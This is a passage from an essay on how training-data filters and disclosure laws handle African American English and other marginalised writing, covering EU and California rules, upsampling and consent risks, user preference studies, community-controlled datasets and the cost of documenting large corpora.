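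Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data. However, the index had added companies and changed some of its questions, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, they must list the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

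The template covers little about filtering. It requires only a general description of measures against illegal content, such as keyword lists or classifiers. This description need not cover the removal of legal text, such as a friendly use of the f-slur. A company could comply without publishing its blocklist, describing its quality filter or reporting how many pages each removed. The list of domains would not help the essayist much either, because it would omit a small personal site whether or not the company had used his work.

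The Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation of how they cleaned and filtered their data and how they looked for bias. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but companies do not have to publish it. Most openly released models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires slightly more public disclosure. Developers of generative AI must state whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, and why. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries to comply, but the law requires only a high-level account. A sentence about removing harmful content would probably satisfy it, and would be equally true of C4's blocklist and the much narrower filter in ROOTS.

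### Why more text may not be enough

If filters remove too much AAE, an obvious remedy is to add some back, and the quickest way would be to repeat the AAE documents that remain. About 0.077% of C4's documents are labelled AAE, so raising that share to 1% would mean including each of them about 13 times.

Repeating a text in the training data makes a model more likely to memorise it, including any names or personal stories it contains. If the scarcest writing were repeated most to balance the data, the people who wrote it would run the greatest risk of having it reproduced. For a gay teenager who writes under a pseudonym, that could be worse than having their writing left out of the data.

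Much of the text would also be unsuitable, since about half of C4's texts with AAE features probably did not come from native speakers. Deas and colleagues quote one advertisement that told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. Including thirteen copies of such caricatures in the training data would teach them to a model more thoroughly. The annotators also found Hawaiian Creole, which a model could confuse with AAE because the two share some features.

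Collecting new text raises the question of consent. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more AAE text without involving its speakers could increase privacy risks and misrepresentation. They want speakers to help choose sources, especially for models used in medicine and law, where AAE speakers already face worse treatment.

Builders of large datasets have found consent hard to obtain. Laurençon and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to identify the individual authors in a web crawl. Soldaini and colleagues, who built Dolma, considered having people license their data or place it in a trust. They decided against this because Dolma was meant to resemble the training data of leading models, none of which used such data. Instead, they offered a way to request removal, which helps only people who know their writing is in the dataset.

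### Understanding AAE and answering in it

More AAE in the training data might help a model understand AAE speakers, but they may not want it to reply in AAE. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite a chatbot's replies in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the results across 100 conversations. They preferred the standard English version on every quality of the conversation itself, and the gap was especially large for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

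Heavy African American English (AAE) did worst, probably because the models relied on exaggerated phonetic spellings. The replies were supposed to resemble a middle-aged woman's, but evaluators said most of the models sounded like a young man. In a spoken version with eight evaluators, an African American voice reading standard English was more popular than a standard American voice. The students may therefore have objected more to a bad written imitation than to any sign of Black identity.

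The conversations were also rather artificial. Finch and colleagues converted only the chatbot's side, so it replied in AAE to a user who wrote in standard English. The students read these exchanges but did not take part. Someone who writes to a chatbot in AAE might react differently when it replies in AAE.

A larger survey had more mixed results. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) reports on 104 Black Americans who were asked which variety they would want in different situations. Most responses were for either standard English or an option to switch. Participants preferred standard English for completing emails, while more of them accepted automatic adaptation in text messages. They wanted control, which depends more on product design than on training data.

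Sandoval and colleagues also found that three models could already write plausible AAE when given a few examples. Black American annotators judged GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews to contain more AAE features than the real speakers' words (1.18 versus 0.18 on a scale from −2 to 2), which may mean the model was exaggerating the dialect. On average, they also found Llama 3's imitations of tweets slightly mocking, but not the original tweets. Models can therefore reproduce the surface features of AAE despite seeing little of it in training, and adding text indiscriminately might only reinforce any such exaggeration.

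Neither study measured how well a model understands AAE. A developer can reasonably want a model that understands "She be telling people she eight" and replies in standard English unless the user asks for something else. For that purpose, a smaller amount of ordinary writing and conversation willingly contributed by AAE speakers would be more useful than a large collection of imitations.

### Data under a community's control

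Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown how a community can collect its own training data. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system.

Te Hiku regards itself as the recordings' guardian, not their owner. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, allows others to use the data only for purposes that benefit Māori. Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted to buy access. Contributors know who holds their recordings and have an organisation to complain to, unlike people whose writing is collected in a web crawl.

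Controlling one collection does not give a community control over recordings of its language elsewhere on the web. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 1,381 hours of audio in te reo Māori, more than four times as much as the 2018 campaign produced, and Te Hiku criticised the company for doing so without Māori consent. The campaign's 300 hours of speech are plenty for a speech recogniser in one language, but they amount to fewer than three million words, a negligible share of a corpus with trillions.

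AAE has no equivalent of a tribal broadcaster, though universities can fill part of that role. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, has collected about 600 hours of AAE speech in a project with Google. Howard owns the recordings and controls who may use them. Gay writers would be harder to organise, since they share no institution and many have reasons not to join a list.

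A small collection can still help developers test filters, even if they never add it to the training data. Suppose that speakers of African American English contribute 2,000 harmless texts and a filter removes 300 of them. The developer then knows that the filter removes about 15% of such texts, give or take 1.6 percentage points, and can compare that rate with the rate for similar texts in standard English.

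### Can anyone document trillions of words?

Training datasets are now too large to document if documenting them requires people to read them. Dolma contains about 2.3 trillion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 77,000 years to read it. Soldaini and colleagues, who built Dolma, accept that a full inspection is impossible and that existing tools cannot assess every document. BigScience tried to identify the origin of every source in a corpus a ninth the size of Dolma, which took hundreds of volunteers.

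A statistical description is much more practical. Soldaini and colleagues estimated that their software could apply filters like C4's to 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days on one large rented computer. A program that labels each page's likely dialect or subject might be slower, but it would still cost little compared with training a large model. Outside researchers have already run a dialect model over several complete corpora, so Bender and colleagues were too pessimistic about documenting large datasets afterwards.

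People would still have to check the labels. A random sample of 1,000 documents from C4 would contain only about one labelled AAE, so a developer should sample from the labelled documents instead. If AAE speakers read 1,000 of those, they could estimate the share that is genuine to within

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

At three minutes per document, this would take each reader 50 hours. The developer should do the same for documents that each filter removed, and would need to keep at least a random sample of them. Any company that can afford to train a leading model can afford this work, and could publish the results without releasing the text.

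A strict size limit of "only as much data as can be documented" would rule out every leading model. Developers could feasibly follow a weaker version by publishing their filters, reporting what each one removed, and having the people affected check samples. This would have exposed the problem with C4's blocklist before anyone trained a model on the dataset.

Automation covers only part of what Bender and colleagues meant by documentation. Counting pages cannot establish whether the people who wrote them agreed to their use as training data, and a program that checks for AAE will not detect that a filter also removes Dalit writers' accounts of caste. Current language models could help with the second problem by reading removed pages and suggesting groups that nobody had thought to count. However, some developers already use such models to choose their training data, and a model that mistakes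 a reclaimed slur for abuse when filtering is likely to repeat the mistake when describing the removed pages.
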